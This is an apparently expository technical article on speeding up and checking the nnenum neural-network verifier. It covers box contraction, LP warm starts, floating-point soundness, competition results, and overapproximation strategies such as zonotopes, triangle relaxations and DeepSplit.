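Two inequalities can together shrink a box that neither shrinks alone. This happens in the box [−1, 1]² with α₂ − α₁ ≤ 1 and α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0.5. Each inequality allows α₂ = 1, but the first then requires α₁ ≥ 0 and the second requires α₁ ≤ −0.5, so no point with α₂ = 1 satisfies both. Adding the two inequalities gives 2α₂ ≤ 1.5, so α₂ is at most 0.75. Contract-LP finds this bound, while Contract-Simple leaves the box unchanged. A later neuron with input α₂ − 0.8 would need an LP after Contract-Simple but not after Contract-LP, because the tighter bound already shows that the input is negative.

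Contract-Simple also misses some improvements because it uses each inequality only once. Suppose the first split adds α₂ − α₁ ≤ 0.5, which doesn't shrink the box, and a later split adds α₁ ≤ −0.2, which lowers the upper bound of α₁. Using the first inequality again would now lower the upper bound of α₂ to 0.3, but Contract-Simple doesn't do this. Zhou and colleagues also point out that when a program applies inequalities one after another, their order can affect the result.

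Even the smallest box around a set can be too large to show that a neuron's input keeps the same sign. Over the triangle α₁ + α₂ ≤ −1, the input α₁ + α₂ + 0.9 never exceeds −0.1. But the smallest box around the triangle, [−1, 0]², includes (0, 0), where the input is 0.9. Neither form of contraction can show that the input stays negative over the triangle, so nnenum needs an LP.

### How much time did each test save?

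Bak and colleagues ran each version on all 180 instances of ACAS Xu properties 1 to 4, using a laptop with a 2.7 GHz Xeon processor, and stopped each run after ten minutes. All versions below explore paths in the same depth-first order and use a single thread. Eager includes the zonotope and the witness point, and the two contraction methods build on Eager. Times are in seconds.

| Sign test | Instances finished, of 180 | Property 1, network 1-1 | Property 3, network 1-1 | Property 3, network 1-4 |
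|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 124 | over 600 | 526 | 73 |
| Bounds | 131 | 399 | 232 | 40 |
| Sim | 147 | 166 | 116 | 19 |
| Zono-Bounds | 131 | 359 | 125 | 8 |
| Zono-Sim | 147 | 159 | 80 | 6 |
| Eager | 152 | 129 | 58 | 5 |
| Contract-LP | 157 | 65 | 103 | 7 |
| Contract-Simple | 166 | 50 | 58 | 5 |

Bounds was about twice as fast as Copy, although both solve two LPs per neuron. The copies and extra inequalities evidently took more time than finding exact extremes. Adding the witness point halved the time again, roughly as expected from solving one LP instead of two. It also let the program finish 16 more instances, the largest gain of any change before contraction.

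The zonotope's effects were much more uneven. It clearly helped on property 3, where it reduced the time for network 1-4 from 19 seconds to 6. On property 1, it made almost no difference. Sim and Zono-Sim finished on the same 14 networks. Zono-Sim was faster on nine and slower on five, and the times never differed by more than 12%. Since Bak and colleagues give only one time per instance, some of these differences may be noise. Overall, adding the zonotope to Sim didn't bring any more instances under the ten-minute limit.

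Bak and colleagues attribute the weak results on hard instances to the zonotope's overapproximation error. This fits how the prefilter works. Property 3 covers only a small range of encounters, so the zonotope leaves out fewer splits. Over many splits, the zonotope becomes much larger than the star set, and most of the sums are wasted.

Contraction largely solved this problem. On property 1 and network 1-1, Contract-Simple reduced the time from 129 seconds to 50. On the 19 networks where Eager finished property 1, Contract-Simple was 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast. It also finished the property on 12 networks where Eager did not. On property 3, the zonotope was already accurate enough, so contraction could improve little. The time stayed at 58 seconds for network 1-1 and rose from 5 seconds to 6 for network 3-1.

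Contract-LP produces tighter boxes, but in the published times it was not faster than Contract-Simple on any of the 180 instances. It was still a clear improvement over no contraction on property 1, but not on any instance of properties 3 and 4. On property 3 with network 1-1, it increased the time from 58 seconds to 103. The reason is probably that it solves ten LPs in each child after every split, while an ordinary sign test with a witness point takes only one. To save time overall, the tighter box would have to settle about ten additional sign tests in that child and its descendants. On property 3, the uncontracted zonotope already settled many of them.

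Eager gave a smaller but fairly consistent gain. It reduced the time by 19% on property 1 and by 28% on property 3 for network 1-1, far less than in the example with 50 neurons. That example was close to the best case, and in practice the zonotope already resolves some of the repeated tests with almost no computation.

Together, the changes from Copy to Contract-Simple made some runs about 20 times faster. For property 2 on network 5-6, for example, the time fell from 208 seconds to 10. The shortest runs understate the speedup because every run includes about 0.6 seconds to start Python and load the script. The 14 instances that Contract-Simple didn't finish all belong to property 1.

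These measurements don't show how useful each idea would be on its own, because Bak and colleagues added the changes one after another. They never timed contraction without Eager, for instance. All the networks also have only five inputs. Bak and colleagues expect both contraction methods to take longer with more inputs, especially Contract-LP, which needs two LPs for each input.

### The same tests in other verifiers

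Teuber and colleagues reused the zonotope prefilter and parts of Bak's code in NNEquiv, their tool for comparing two networks. With exact splitting, NNEquiv took 54,390 seconds for nine pairs of networks. Replacing splits with overapproximations reduced this to 2,489 seconds, so the prefilter had not removed the main obstacle. The LP solver was also about ten times slower on digit-recognition networks with 64 inputs than on ACAS Xu networks with five. The number of constraints didn't explain the difference, so Teuber and colleagues suspect that LPs take longer to solve as the number of inputs grows.

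Zhou and colleagues extended Contract-Simple for α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP 2025. Their version, relaxed clipping, applies the same formula to many inequalities and many sets in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). The inequalities can come from splits or from approximate bounds on the network's output. In the second case, clipping removes inputs that the verifier has already proved safe, so it can reduce the number of subproblems as well as shrink the box. In nnenum's exact mode, a smaller box saves LPs but leaves the number of paths unchanged.

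They also found a way to settle neurons like α₁ + α₂ + 0.9 in the triangle example without an LP solver. Their method, complete clipping, subtracts a multiple of the inequality from the neuron's input before computing its maximum over the box. For any β ≥ 0, consider

(α₁ + α₂ + 0.9) − β(α₁ + α₂ + 1)

Inside the triangle, α₁ + α₂ + 1 is at most zero, so this expression is at least as large as the neuron's input. Its maximum over the whole square is therefore an upper bound on the neuron's input over the triangle, and a maximum over a box can be computed as a sum. With β = 1, the expression reduces to −0.1, so the neuron is off throughout the triangle.

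For one inequality, the best β gives the exact bound. Zhou and colleagues find it by sorting the values of β at which one of the coefficients becomes zero. When there are several inequalities, each has its own β, and the method adjusts them one at a time. The resulting bound may not be exact, but it is valid because any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound. On a GPU, the method took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for the commercial LP solver Gurobi, even though they stopped Gurobi after ten iterations. The average errors were similar.

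On the ACAS Xu benchmark from VNN-COMP, the choice between relaxed and complete clipping resembles the one between Contract-Simple and Contract-LP. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN needed about 7.2 million subproblems and 281 seconds for the instances it verified. Relaxed clipping reduced this to 3.1 million subproblems and 151 seconds. Complete clipping needed 1.5 million subproblems but took longer than relaxed clipping, at 169 seconds. On another VNN-COMP benchmark, lsnc, the extra precision of complete clipping saved time. It took 84 seconds, while the fastest version with only relaxed clipping took 98.

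## How are the remaining linear programs solved, and can the answers be trusted?

In exact analysis, nnenum still needs an LP solver to find the sign of any neuron that the zonotope leaves undecided and to check each finished star set against the unsafe set. For ACAS Xu, each LP has only five variables. It starts with the ten inequalities that define the input box, and each split on the path adds one more.

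Property 2 on network 4-2 has 484,555 paths, which are the leaves of a binary tree. Their average depth is at least log₂ 484,555, or about 18.9, so an average LP has at least 29 inequalities by the last layer. The LPs take so much time because there are so many of them. Each one closely resembles the one before, so a solver can reuse part of its work.

### The simplex method and warm starts

The simplex method is the usual way to solve such problems. If an LP over a polytope has a maximum, some corner of the polytope attains it. With p variables, p of the inequalities fix a corner by holding with equality, and these p inequalities form a basis. The simplex method starts at a corner and repeatedly moves along an edge to a neighbouring corner where the objective is larger. Each move replaces one inequality in the basis with another. The method stops when no edge improves the objective. A cold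 start must first find a corner, while a warm start begins from the final basis of an earlier LP.

For example, the maximum of 2α₁ + α₂ over the square −1 ≤ α₁, α₂ ≤ 1 is 3, reached at the corner (1, 1). The basis there consists of α₁ ≤ 1 and α₂ ≤ 1. Adding twice the first inequality to the second gives 2α₁ + α₂ ≤ 3, which proves that no point does better. The multipliers, 2 and 1, must not be negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

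Suppose the next LP has the same constraints but a different objective, α₁ − α₂, as happens when nnenum tests another neuron over the same star set. The corner (1, 1) still belongs to the square, so the old basis is still feasible and the solver can continue from there. One step along an edge leads to (1, −1), where the objective reaches its maximum of 2.

Suppose instead that the objective stays 2α₁ + α₂ but a split adds α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1. The old corner, (1, 1), is no longer feasible, but the multipliers 2 and 1 are still valid and still prove that the maximum is at most 3. Such a basis is called dual feasible. The dual simplex method starts from it and restores feasibility while keeping the multipliers non-negative. Here it again needs only one step, which replaces α₂ ≤ 1 with the new inequality and gives the corner (1, 0). Adding α₁ ≤ 1 and α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1 gives 2α₁ + α₂ ≤ 2, so the value at this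 corner, 2, is the new maximum.

Path enumeration often changes both the constraints and the objective. Suppose the solver has minimized xⱼ and found a negative value, so the neuron splits. The minimizing corner satisfies xⱼ ≤ 0, so it remains feasible in the "off" child, and the next neuron's LP can start from it. In the "on" child, that corner violates the new constraint. The solver can first restore feasibility with the dual simplex method, still minimizing xⱼ, and then switch to the next neuron's objective.

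How much time warm starts could save nnenum is unclear, because the timings that Bak and colleagues published compare ways of avoiding LPs and don't isolate the effect of warm starts. GLPK can store the information a warm start needs, since its problem object has a segment for the basis alongside the problem data. In lp_solve, another free solver, a restart continues from the last basis by default, and a good initial basis can speed up solving considerably, according to the manual page for *reset_basis*.

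Bak and colleagues noted that the commercial solver Gurobi, which some competing tools used, is probably faster than GLPK. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) reports that nnenum could use either solver by 2023. Gurobi remains optional, so users can run nnenum without a licence for it.

### What can rounding do to the answer?

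The proof that path enumeration is sound and complete assumes exact arithmetic. Fast LP solvers use floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits in the common 64-bit format, and they allow tiny constraint violations. Their answers can therefore be slightly wrong, and sometimes the error changes a "yes" to a "no".

If the solver wrongly finds an intersection with the unsafe set, nnenum can detect the mistake by running the network on the point α that the solver returns, which takes almost no time.

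A wrong "infeasible" is more dangerous because it comes with no point to test. If the last LP on a path has a solution but the solver finds none, nnenum discards a set that contains a counterexample. If no other path is unsafe, nnenum then reports an unsafe network as safe, which makes it unsound.

Errors in sign tests can also lead to a wrong "safe", but small ones usually do less harm. Suppose the true minimum of xⱼ is −10⁻⁹ and the solver returns 0. nnenum then treats the neuron as always on, so for inputs where xⱼ is negative, it passes on xⱼ instead of 0. The search still covers every input, and the error at this neuron is at most 10⁻⁹. Later layers can magnify the error, but it changes the verdict only if the outputs come very close to the boundary of the unsafe set. If nnenum instead splits a neuron unnecessarily, it only adds an empty or nearly empty set to the search.

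Bak and colleagues did not account for rounding, mostly because they had no LP solver that was both fast and able to round outward. Outward rounding means rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the true range always lies inside the computed one. They point out that Reluplex, Marabou, ERAN and NNV also rely on numerical LP solving, although some verifiers based on other methods handle rounding soundly. On the ACAS Xu benchmarks, nnenum's results agreed with those of Marabou, Neurify and NNV. This is good evidence against large errors, but tools that round in similar ways could share small ones.

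Teuber and colleagues ran into the problem when they extended path enumeration to pairs of networks. If one network is a copy of the other with slightly rounded weights, matching neurons split the input space along almost the same plane, leaving a very thin set between the two cuts. LP solvers tend to have numerical problems when the feasible set is very small. They therefore used 64-bit numbers by default and, before dropping a branch, checked at least once that it was infeasible with an exact solver, which stores numbers as fractions and never rounds. They write that this mitigates most of the numerical problems.

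SoPlex already supports exact solutions for LPs with rational data and can start from an earlier basis. Exact arithmetic is standard in SMT solvers, which decide logical formulas that contain arithmetic. But de Oliveira and Monniaux note in *Experiments on the feasibility of using a floating-point simplex* that most other fields use floating-point methods because people consider them far more efficient. Teuber and colleagues compromise by using the exact solver only to confirm the answers that could make the verifier unsound.

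An exact LP solver doesn't remove every error. The inequalities it receives come from c and G, which the program has already multiplied by one weight matrix after another in floating-point arithmetic, so rounding has made the problem slightly wrong before the solver starts.

### Attacks that exploit rounding

Rounding errors matter even if they affect only rare borderline cases, because an attacker can search for those cases. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) efficiently found inputs to an already trained network that disproved a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. They conclude that a reliable verifier must model rounding accurately or conservatively, both in its own calculations and in the network's. As Bak and colleagues describe it, nnenum's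 exact mode does not model rounding in either way.

Even a verifier with perfect arithmetic would have a separate problem, which is rounding in the network itself. Verifiers usually analyse the mathematical function that the weights define, but the deployed network computes an approximation that depends on the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 when computed from left to right, because representable numbers of that size are 8 apart and the 1 is rounded away. If the subtraction comes first, the result is 1. A neuron that computes this sum could therefore be active with one software library and inactive with another.

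Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack. They built networks that detect the order or precision of operations in the environment where they run and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. They distinguish theoretical soundness, which means correctly bounding the output that exact arithmetic would give, from practical soundness, which means bounding the output that the deployed network actually produces. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness for interval analysis and its variants, and argue that practical soundness takes much more computation.

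A malicious designer has to build such networks, so they matter most when verifying a network from an untrusted source. Jia and Rinard's first attack is more worrying for ordinary use because it only required choosing the inputs.

### Has nnenum given wrong answers in competitions?

VNN-COMP provides some evidence about how often errors occur in practice. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample. The organizers then run the network on it in onnxruntime, a standard program. If the output is unsafe, every tool that answered "safe" was wrong.

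In 2023, nnenum solved 319 instances and received no penalties. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that it solved 1,398 in the 2024 main track and received two penalties. One was on safeNLP, a set of 1,080 questions about small text classifiers, where nnenum answered 963 correctly. The other was on linearizenn, where three other tools found 59 safe instances and one unsafe. nnenum got credit for 59 safe ones, so the penalty must have been for the unsafe one.

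That doesn't necessarily mean nnenum called it safe. The organizers counted missing counterexamples together with incorrect results, so nnenum may have found the violation but failed to supply a valid counterexample. Two other tools, NeuralSAT and CORA, received hundreds of penalties between them that year because their output didn't match the expected format. The scores don't link nnenum's two penalties to rounding.

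In 2025, the competition's organizers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that accepts counterexamples that miss the unsafe set by up to 10⁻⁶. The tolerance raised the number of penalties from 0 to 19 for NNV, from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT. Each of these tools lost credit for as many "safe" answers as it gained penalties. PyRAT, which its developers describe as sound under floating-point arithmetic, still went from 0 to 2. nnenum had no penalties under either rule and kept credit for all 1,596 of its answers.

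This is a good record, but the scoring can miss a wrong "safe" result from nnenum if no other tool finds a counterexample. Using Gurobi to solve the linear programs wouldn't rule out such errors. In 2023, the α,β-CROWN team found that Marabou was unsound on some image-recognition networks, and it turned out that Gurobi could report "infeasible" where counterexamples should exist. Those networks contain operations that nnenum doesn't handle, so the problem may not affect nnenum.

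### Tests with known answers, and proofs

Testing verifiers on problems with known answers can expose hidden errors. The SAT ReLU benchmark, which nnenum entered in 2025, contains 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables, each encoded as a network with one hidden layer. The first output reaches 1 when the inputs satisfy the formula, and the second is positive whenever an input is not exactly 0 or 1. Counterexamples are therefore isolated points at corners of the input box. They are an extreme case of the small feasible sets that caused problems for Teuber and colleagues, so the benchmark should be a demanding test of an LP-based verifier. Kaulen and colleagues plan to explore using known answers like these to judge results in future competitions.

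As a stronger safeguard, the verifier could supply a proof with every "safe" answer, and a simpler program could check that proof. Kaulen and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP. A single infeasible LP always has a short proof, which is a list of non-negative multipliers that combine the inequalities into a contradiction. In the two-neuron network from the section on path enumeration, one path required α₁ + α₂ ≥ 2.5, while the input box required α₁ ≤ 1 and α₂ ≤ 1. Adding the last two gives α₁ + α₂ ≤ 2, which contradicts the first. With five variables, a contradiction never needs more than six inequalities.

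The multipliers don't even have to be exact. Suppose rounding changes the multiplier for α₁ ≤ 1 from 1 to 0.9999. Combining the inequalities now gives

0.0001α₁ − 0.5001 ≥ 0

The α₁ terms no longer cancel, but α₁ is at most 1, so the left side is at most −0.5 and the contradiction remains. A checker can do this calculation with exact fractions or outward rounding, even if a fast floating-point solver found the multipliers. The same method can confirm a bound on a neuron's input, much as any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound in complete clipping.

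A proof for a whole network would need such a list for every path and for every sign test that ruled out a split. For property 2 on network 4-2, the final checks alone would require 484,555 lists. The checker would also have to account for the rounding in c and G, or recompute them exactly from the weights. Even then, the proof would cover only the network as a mathematical function, and the deployed version could round differently.

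## When does nnenum overapproximate instead of splitting?

Exact analysis does not depend on how far the outputs are from the unsafe set. On network 1-1, the score in ACAS Xu property 1 stays far below its threshold, yet the fastest exact version needed 50 seconds because it followed every activation path to the end. In the two-neuron example, where y never exceeds 2, exact analysis builds the same four star sets whether the threshold is 2.5 or 2,500.

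With a margin this large, a rough answer is enough. Instead of splitting at an undecided neuron, a verifier can replace the ReLU with a simpler region that contains every possible input-output pair. The set stays in one piece but gains some unreachable points. If the resulting output set misses the unsafe set, every path inside it is safe, and the verifier doesn't have to enumerate them. In the slides for the 2020 talk, Bak proposed combining the two approaches, noting that neither is always best and that the challenge is choosing between them.

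### The triangle relaxation

Suppose a neuron's input x lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Over this range, the graph of the ReLU consists of two line segments, from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and from there to (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains both is the triangle with these three corners. If r is the neuron's output, the triangle is

r ≥ 0,  r ≥ x,  r ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

To put the triangle into a star set, the program adds a new variable β for the neuron's output. It sets cⱼ and row j of G to zero, adds a column to G with a single 1 in row j, and adds three inequalities to P:

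β ≥ 0,  β ≥ cⱼ + Gⱼα,  β ≤ u(cⱼ + Gⱼα − l)/(u − l)

Here cⱼ and Gⱼ are the values before the change. As *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) explains, NNV's approximate mode treats every undecided neuron this way, so a single star set covers all the outputs.

Each relaxed neuron makes the LPs larger. After 100 relaxations, an LP for an ACAS Xu network has 105 variables instead of five, and 300 more inequalities. The triangle also requires numerical values for l and u, while a split requires only the sign of the neuron's input. Any valid bounds give a valid triangle, but looser bounds give a bigger one. For example, if x ranges from −2 to 2 and the bounds are exact, the top edge reaches 2 at x = 2. If the computed upper bound is 4 instead, the top edge at the same point is about 2.67.

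### Three ways to relax a ReLU with a zonotope

A zonotope can't store a triangle, but it can store a parallelogram. Choose a slope λ between 0 and 1 and enclose the ReLU between two parallel lines:

λx ≤ r ≤ λx + m,  where m = max(−λl, (1 − λ)u)

The gap between the ReLU and the lower line is zero at x = 0, −λl at x = l and (1 − λ)u at x = u, so m is the largest gap. In the zonotope, nnenum multiplies row j of G by λ, replaces cⱼ with λcⱼ + m/2, and adds a column with m/2 in row j. The new column has its own variable, which ranges from −1 to 1 independently of the others. Bounds are still simple sums, with one extra term for each relaxed neuron.

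Three slopes are natural choices:

- With **λ = u/(u − l)**, both ends of the range have the same gap, and m = −lu/(u − l). This gives the parallelogram with the smallest area, −lu, which is twice the area of the triangle.
- With **λ = 0**, the region is the box 0 ≤ r ≤ u. It never allows a negative output, but it loses all connection between the neuron's output and its input.
- With **λ = 1**, the region is x ≤ r ≤ x − l. It fits well when the neuron is on over most of its range.

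According to Bak's web page for the tool, nnenum combines three types of zonotope with triangle relaxations in star sets. Teuber and colleagues say Bak reused the parallelogram method from earlier work by Singh and others.

The two-neuron network, where h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂ both range from −2 to 2, shows why it helps to have more than one type. The smallest parallelogram has λ = 1/2 and m = 1. Applying it to both neurons and adding their outputs gives

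½(h₁ + h₂) ≤ y ≤ ½(h₁ + h₂) + 2

Since h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, this means that y lies between x₁ and x₁ + 2, and so between −1 and 3. The other relaxations give different ranges:

| Relaxation of both neurons | Region for each neuron, with input h and output r | Area of the region | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | r ≥ 0, r ≥ h, r ≤ h/2 + 1 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Zonotope, λ = 1/2 | h/2 ≤ r ≤ h/2 + 1 | 4 | −1 to 3 |
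| Zonotope, λ = 0 | 0 ≤ r ≤ 2 | 8 | 0 to 4 |
| Zonotope, λ = 1 | h ≤ r ≤ h + 2 | 8 | −2 to 6 |
| None (exact analysis) | r = max(0, h) | 0 | 0 to 2 |

If outputs of 3.5 or more are unsafe, the smallest parallelogram proves the property without splitting or solving an LP. If outputs of −0.5 or less are unsafe, the parallelogram fails because its lower edge goes below zero, which the ReLU never does. The box proves this second property even though it has twice the area, because area only measures the error at one neuron and the result depends on the direction in which that error pushes the output.

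The slope λ = 1 does badly here but well in other cases. If a neuron's input h lies between −1 and 3 and a later layer subtracts h from the neuron's output, the true difference lies between 0 and 1. The relaxation with λ = 1 gives exactly that range, while the smallest parallelogram gives −0.75 to 1 and the box gives −3 to 4.

The triangle lies inside all three parallelograms when all four shapes use the same bounds, so a star set with triangles is at least as accurate as any of the zonotopes. The zonotopes are worth trying because they need no LPs.

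In 2023, nnenum gained an option that, according to Brix and colleagues, propagates a single lower and a single upper bound for each neuron, similar to DeepPoly and CROWN. Such methods keep the top edge of the triangle and only one of its two lower edges. *DEEPSPLIT* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2021) describes a common rule that minimizes the area by choosing r ≥ 0 if u is smaller than −l, and r ≥ x otherwise. The two lines don't have to be parallel, so the region is not a parallelogram. To bound an output, the program works backwards through the network, substituting one layer's bounds at a time.

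### Trying an approximation before each split

Bak describes the method in *nnenum* as using fast abstractions and splitting ReLUs when these can't prove the property. Combined with the path enumeration loop, this works as follows:

1. Take a star set off the waiting list and move it forward exactly until it reaches an undecided neuron.
2. Push a zonotope that contains it through the rest of the network, relaxing every undecided neuron on the way. If the output zonotope misses U, the star set is safe and the program discards it.
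3. If the zonotopes overlap U, try again with a star set and triangle relaxations. This takes longer but adds fewer unreachable points.
4. If the relaxed star set also overlaps U, go back to the exact star set from step 1, split it at the undecided neuron, and put both children on the list.

The attempts in steps 2 and 3 start from the current neuron, so they don't repeat the work on earlier layers. The relaxations can also share results. For instance, if a zonotope shows that a later neuron is always on, the star set doesn't need a triangle relaxation for it.

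The method is still complete. When an overapproximation fails to prove the property, nnenum splits on a neuron rather than returning a verdict. Once it has split every undecided neuron on a path, the analysis of that path is exact. In the worst case, nnenum explores all the paths that exact analysis would.

With a threshold of 2.5, the two-neuron example needs some splitting. Relaxing both neurons gives y ≤ 3, which exceeds the threshold. The LP for the triangle relaxation might return the input (1, 0) with y = 3, but running the network on this input gives y = 2, so it is not a counterexample. Then nnenum splits on h₁.

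Where h₁ ≤ 0, the first neuron contributes nothing. Relaxing the second gives y ≤ h₂/2 + 1, which is at most 2, so this half is safe without another split. Where h₁ ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs h₁ exactly, and relaxing the second gives

y ≤ h₁ + h₂/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1

At (1, 1) this bound is 3, although the true output is 2. The program therefore splits this half on h₂, and both parts are safe. The search ends with three sets instead of four, after two splits instead of three, but it also runs three approximations, two of which fail. On such a small network, exact analysis would probably have been faster.

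### Why approximating first can slow the search down

That trade-off also appears on real networks. Abstraction refinement is a classic technique in formal methods, but Bak reports that applying it directly to neural networks reduces performance, because overapproximation error builds up from layer to layer in what he calls an "error snowball". According to Teuber and colleagues' summary of the experiments, a loop that overapproximates everything and then refines from the first layer onwards is sometimes slower than exact analysis.

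Adding a third neuron to the example, with input h₃ = y − 2.5, shows how this happens. Since y never exceeds 2, h₃ is at most −0.5, so the neuron is always off and outputs zero. But after the smallest-area relaxation of the first two neurons, the computed range of y is −1 to 3, which gives h₃ a range of −3.5 to 0.5. The program therefore treats the third neuron as undecided and relaxes it too, with λ = 0.125 and m = 0.4375. The neuron's computed output now ranges from about −0.44 to 0.5, although its true output is always zero. The next layer multiplies this error by its weights and adds it to the errors from other neurons, which can make more neurons appear undecided.

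Teuber and colleagues call a split on such a neuron a ghost split. On an ACAS Xu network, they found far more candidates for splitting with approximate propagation than with exact propagation. Only a split on the first undecided neuron is certain to be real, because no relaxation comes before it. Later neurons might become decided once the program splits an earlier one. This is a good reason to split in network order, which path enumeration already does.

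Failed attempts also take time. A program that tries an approximation before every split fails once for each split it makes. If approximations succeed only at the very end of a path, an instance with 484,555 paths requires 484,554 failed attempts in addition to the exact analysis. Each attempt may have to push a set through several layers and solve LPs.

Teuber and colleagues estimate how many paths the approximations must save to make up for this. Let c be the time to check a finished set against the property, and d the time to move a set to its next split. Exact analysis of n paths takes time proportional to n(c + 2d). The refinement loop ends with a smaller number of sets, n*, but it also checks at every split, so its time is at least proportional to n*(2c + 2d). To break even, approximation must remove a quarter of the sets if c and d are equal, and half if checking takes most of the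 time. These figures assume that the approximations take no time, so the real thresholds are higher.

This is why the result depends on the property. Overapproximation can let nnenum skip a huge number of paths when the outputs stay far from the unsafe set, as in property 1. Most attempts fail until few undecided neurons remain if the outputs are close to the unsafe set almost everywhere.

### How early should approximation begin?

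One remedy, which Bak proposed in a 2020 workshop paper on *execution-guided overapproximation*, is to reverse the direction of ordinary abstraction refinement, which starts with every neuron relaxed and removes relaxations. According to Henriksen and Lomuscio, Bak's procedure starts with no neurons relaxed and gradually relaxes more of them.

In the example with threshold 2.5, a search in this direction could begin with the path on which both neurons are on, where nothing is relaxed and y is at most 2. Next it could relax h₂ while h₁ stays on. The bound rises to 3, so this relaxation is too coarse, and relaxing h₁ as well would also fail. This is because, with triangle relaxations, the set for the whole square contains the set for each half, so if the set for one half overlaps the unsafe set, the set for the whole square does too. A search that starts with nothing relaxed can therefore skip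 attempts that are bound to fail, while a search that starts with the most relaxation has to try each of them.

The direction matters less if the program can predict where approximation will start to succeed. Teuber and colleagues tested this in NNEquiv, their tool for comparing two networks. They suggest splitting every undecided neuron at first and then switching to approximation, and they tried several rules for when to switch. Their times, summed over nine pairs of networks, were:

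| Version of NNEquiv | Total time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Exact analysis | 54,390 |
| Relax everything, then split the first undecided neuron after each failure | 2,489 |
| The same, with smaller LPs | 1,631 |
| Switch at the greatest depth needed so far | 19,191 |
| Switch one split earlier than on the previous path | 1,553 |
| Switch at the best depth, known in advance | 635 |

Smaller LPs helped because splits after a relaxation involve the new variables as well as the inputs. NNEquiv keeps only the inputs in the LP and replaces the new variables' terms in each inequality with their smallest possible value. For example, if ε is a new variable between −1 and 1, the inequality α₁ + 0.5ε ≤ 0.2 becomes α₁ ≤ 0.7. This condition is weaker, so it keeps every input that could satisfy the original inequality.

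The greatest depth so far was a poor predictor because a single difficult path made the program split too much on all later ones. Using the previous path's depth worked better. Teuber and colleagues found that the required depth changes in phases, so neighbouring paths often need similar numbers of splits. Subtracting one from the previous depth lets the program detect when the search becomes easier. This rule still improved on the plain loop with smaller LPs by only 5%, while perfect predictions would have taken less than half the time.

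The benchmark probably overstates the benefit over exact analysis, since Teuber and colleagues chose input sets that were hard for the exact version. The plain loop was slower than exact analysis on some instances and faster on others, which agrees with Bak's finding. The times also come from a different task, so they don't measure how much each idea helped in nnenum.

nnenum's progress is clearest on the ACAS Xu benchmark. The best exact version, running on a single thread, left 14 instances of property 1 unfinished after ten minutes. According to Bak's page, nnenum verified every ACAS Xu instance in under ten seconds in the 2020 competition. Parallel search and different hardware account for some of the difference.

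Splits can be postponed, but Bak and colleagues found it usually better to do sign tests early. In exact analysis, a postponed split still has to happen, but with approximation it may be unnecessary. Approximation also makes early bounds more useful, because they settle signs and determine the size of each triangle or parallelogram. NNEquiv therefore uses LP bounds for its parallelograms once it has made an exact split. Before that, the polytope is still a box, so the LPs would not give tighter bounds than the zonotope's sums.

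### Which neuron should be split?

Splitting in network order avoids ghost splits, but the first undecided neuron may have little influence on the output. Henriksen and Lomuscio's verifier, DeepSplit, estimates how much each split would help. A split's direct effect is to remove the neuron's own relaxation error from the output, and its indirect effect is to improve the relaxations of later neurons.

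Both effects appear in the three-neuron example. On the side where h₁ ≤ 0, the split removes the first neuron's error, so the bound on y falls from 3 to 2. As a result, h₃ is at most −0.5, so the third neuron is off and its error disappears too, without a split on h₃.

DeepSplit estimates an earlier neuron's indirect effect from the fraction of each later neuron's error that would disappear if the earlier neuron's error were removed. If the earlier neuron adds an error of e to the upper end, u, of a later neuron's range, removing e would lower the upper end to u − e. If that reached zero, the later neuron would be off and have no error. DeepSplit therefore takes e/u as the fraction removed, multiplies it by the later neuron's own score, and adds up the results for all later neurons, working backwards from the last hidden layer.

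Henriksen and Lomuscio ran DeepSplit with and without the indirect effect on a digit-recognition network with two hidden layers. Both versions solved 75 cases. With both effects, the search took 31.6 seconds and explored 8,643 branches on average. With the direct effect alone, it took 429.9 seconds and explored 174,040 branches, about 20 times as many. This suggests that much of the harm from a loose relaxation comes from its effect on later layers, even in a network this shallow.

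They also compared DeepSplit with the 2020 competition version of nnenum on the same computer, with a 30-minute limit per case. On fully connected digit networks, DeepSplit was 157 times as fast as nnenum by their measure and had 21% fewer timeouts. On convolutional networks, it was 7.4 times as fast and had 35% fewer timeouts. The speed figures compare total times on each tool's fastest cases, so they are weak evidence about performance on the hardest ones. On the fully connected networks, nnenum proved 107 cases safe, only two fewer than DeepSplit.

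Henriksen and Lomuscio attribute their better scaling to starting with a relaxed network, which Bak's workshop method does not do. The comparison can't establish this, because the tools also compute bounds differently and choose different neurons to split. The image networks also have hundreds of inputs, while nnenum's best results came from ACAS Xu networks, which have five. Approximating first plausibly suits large input spaces, where there are too many paths to enumerate exactly, while splitting first suits small ones.

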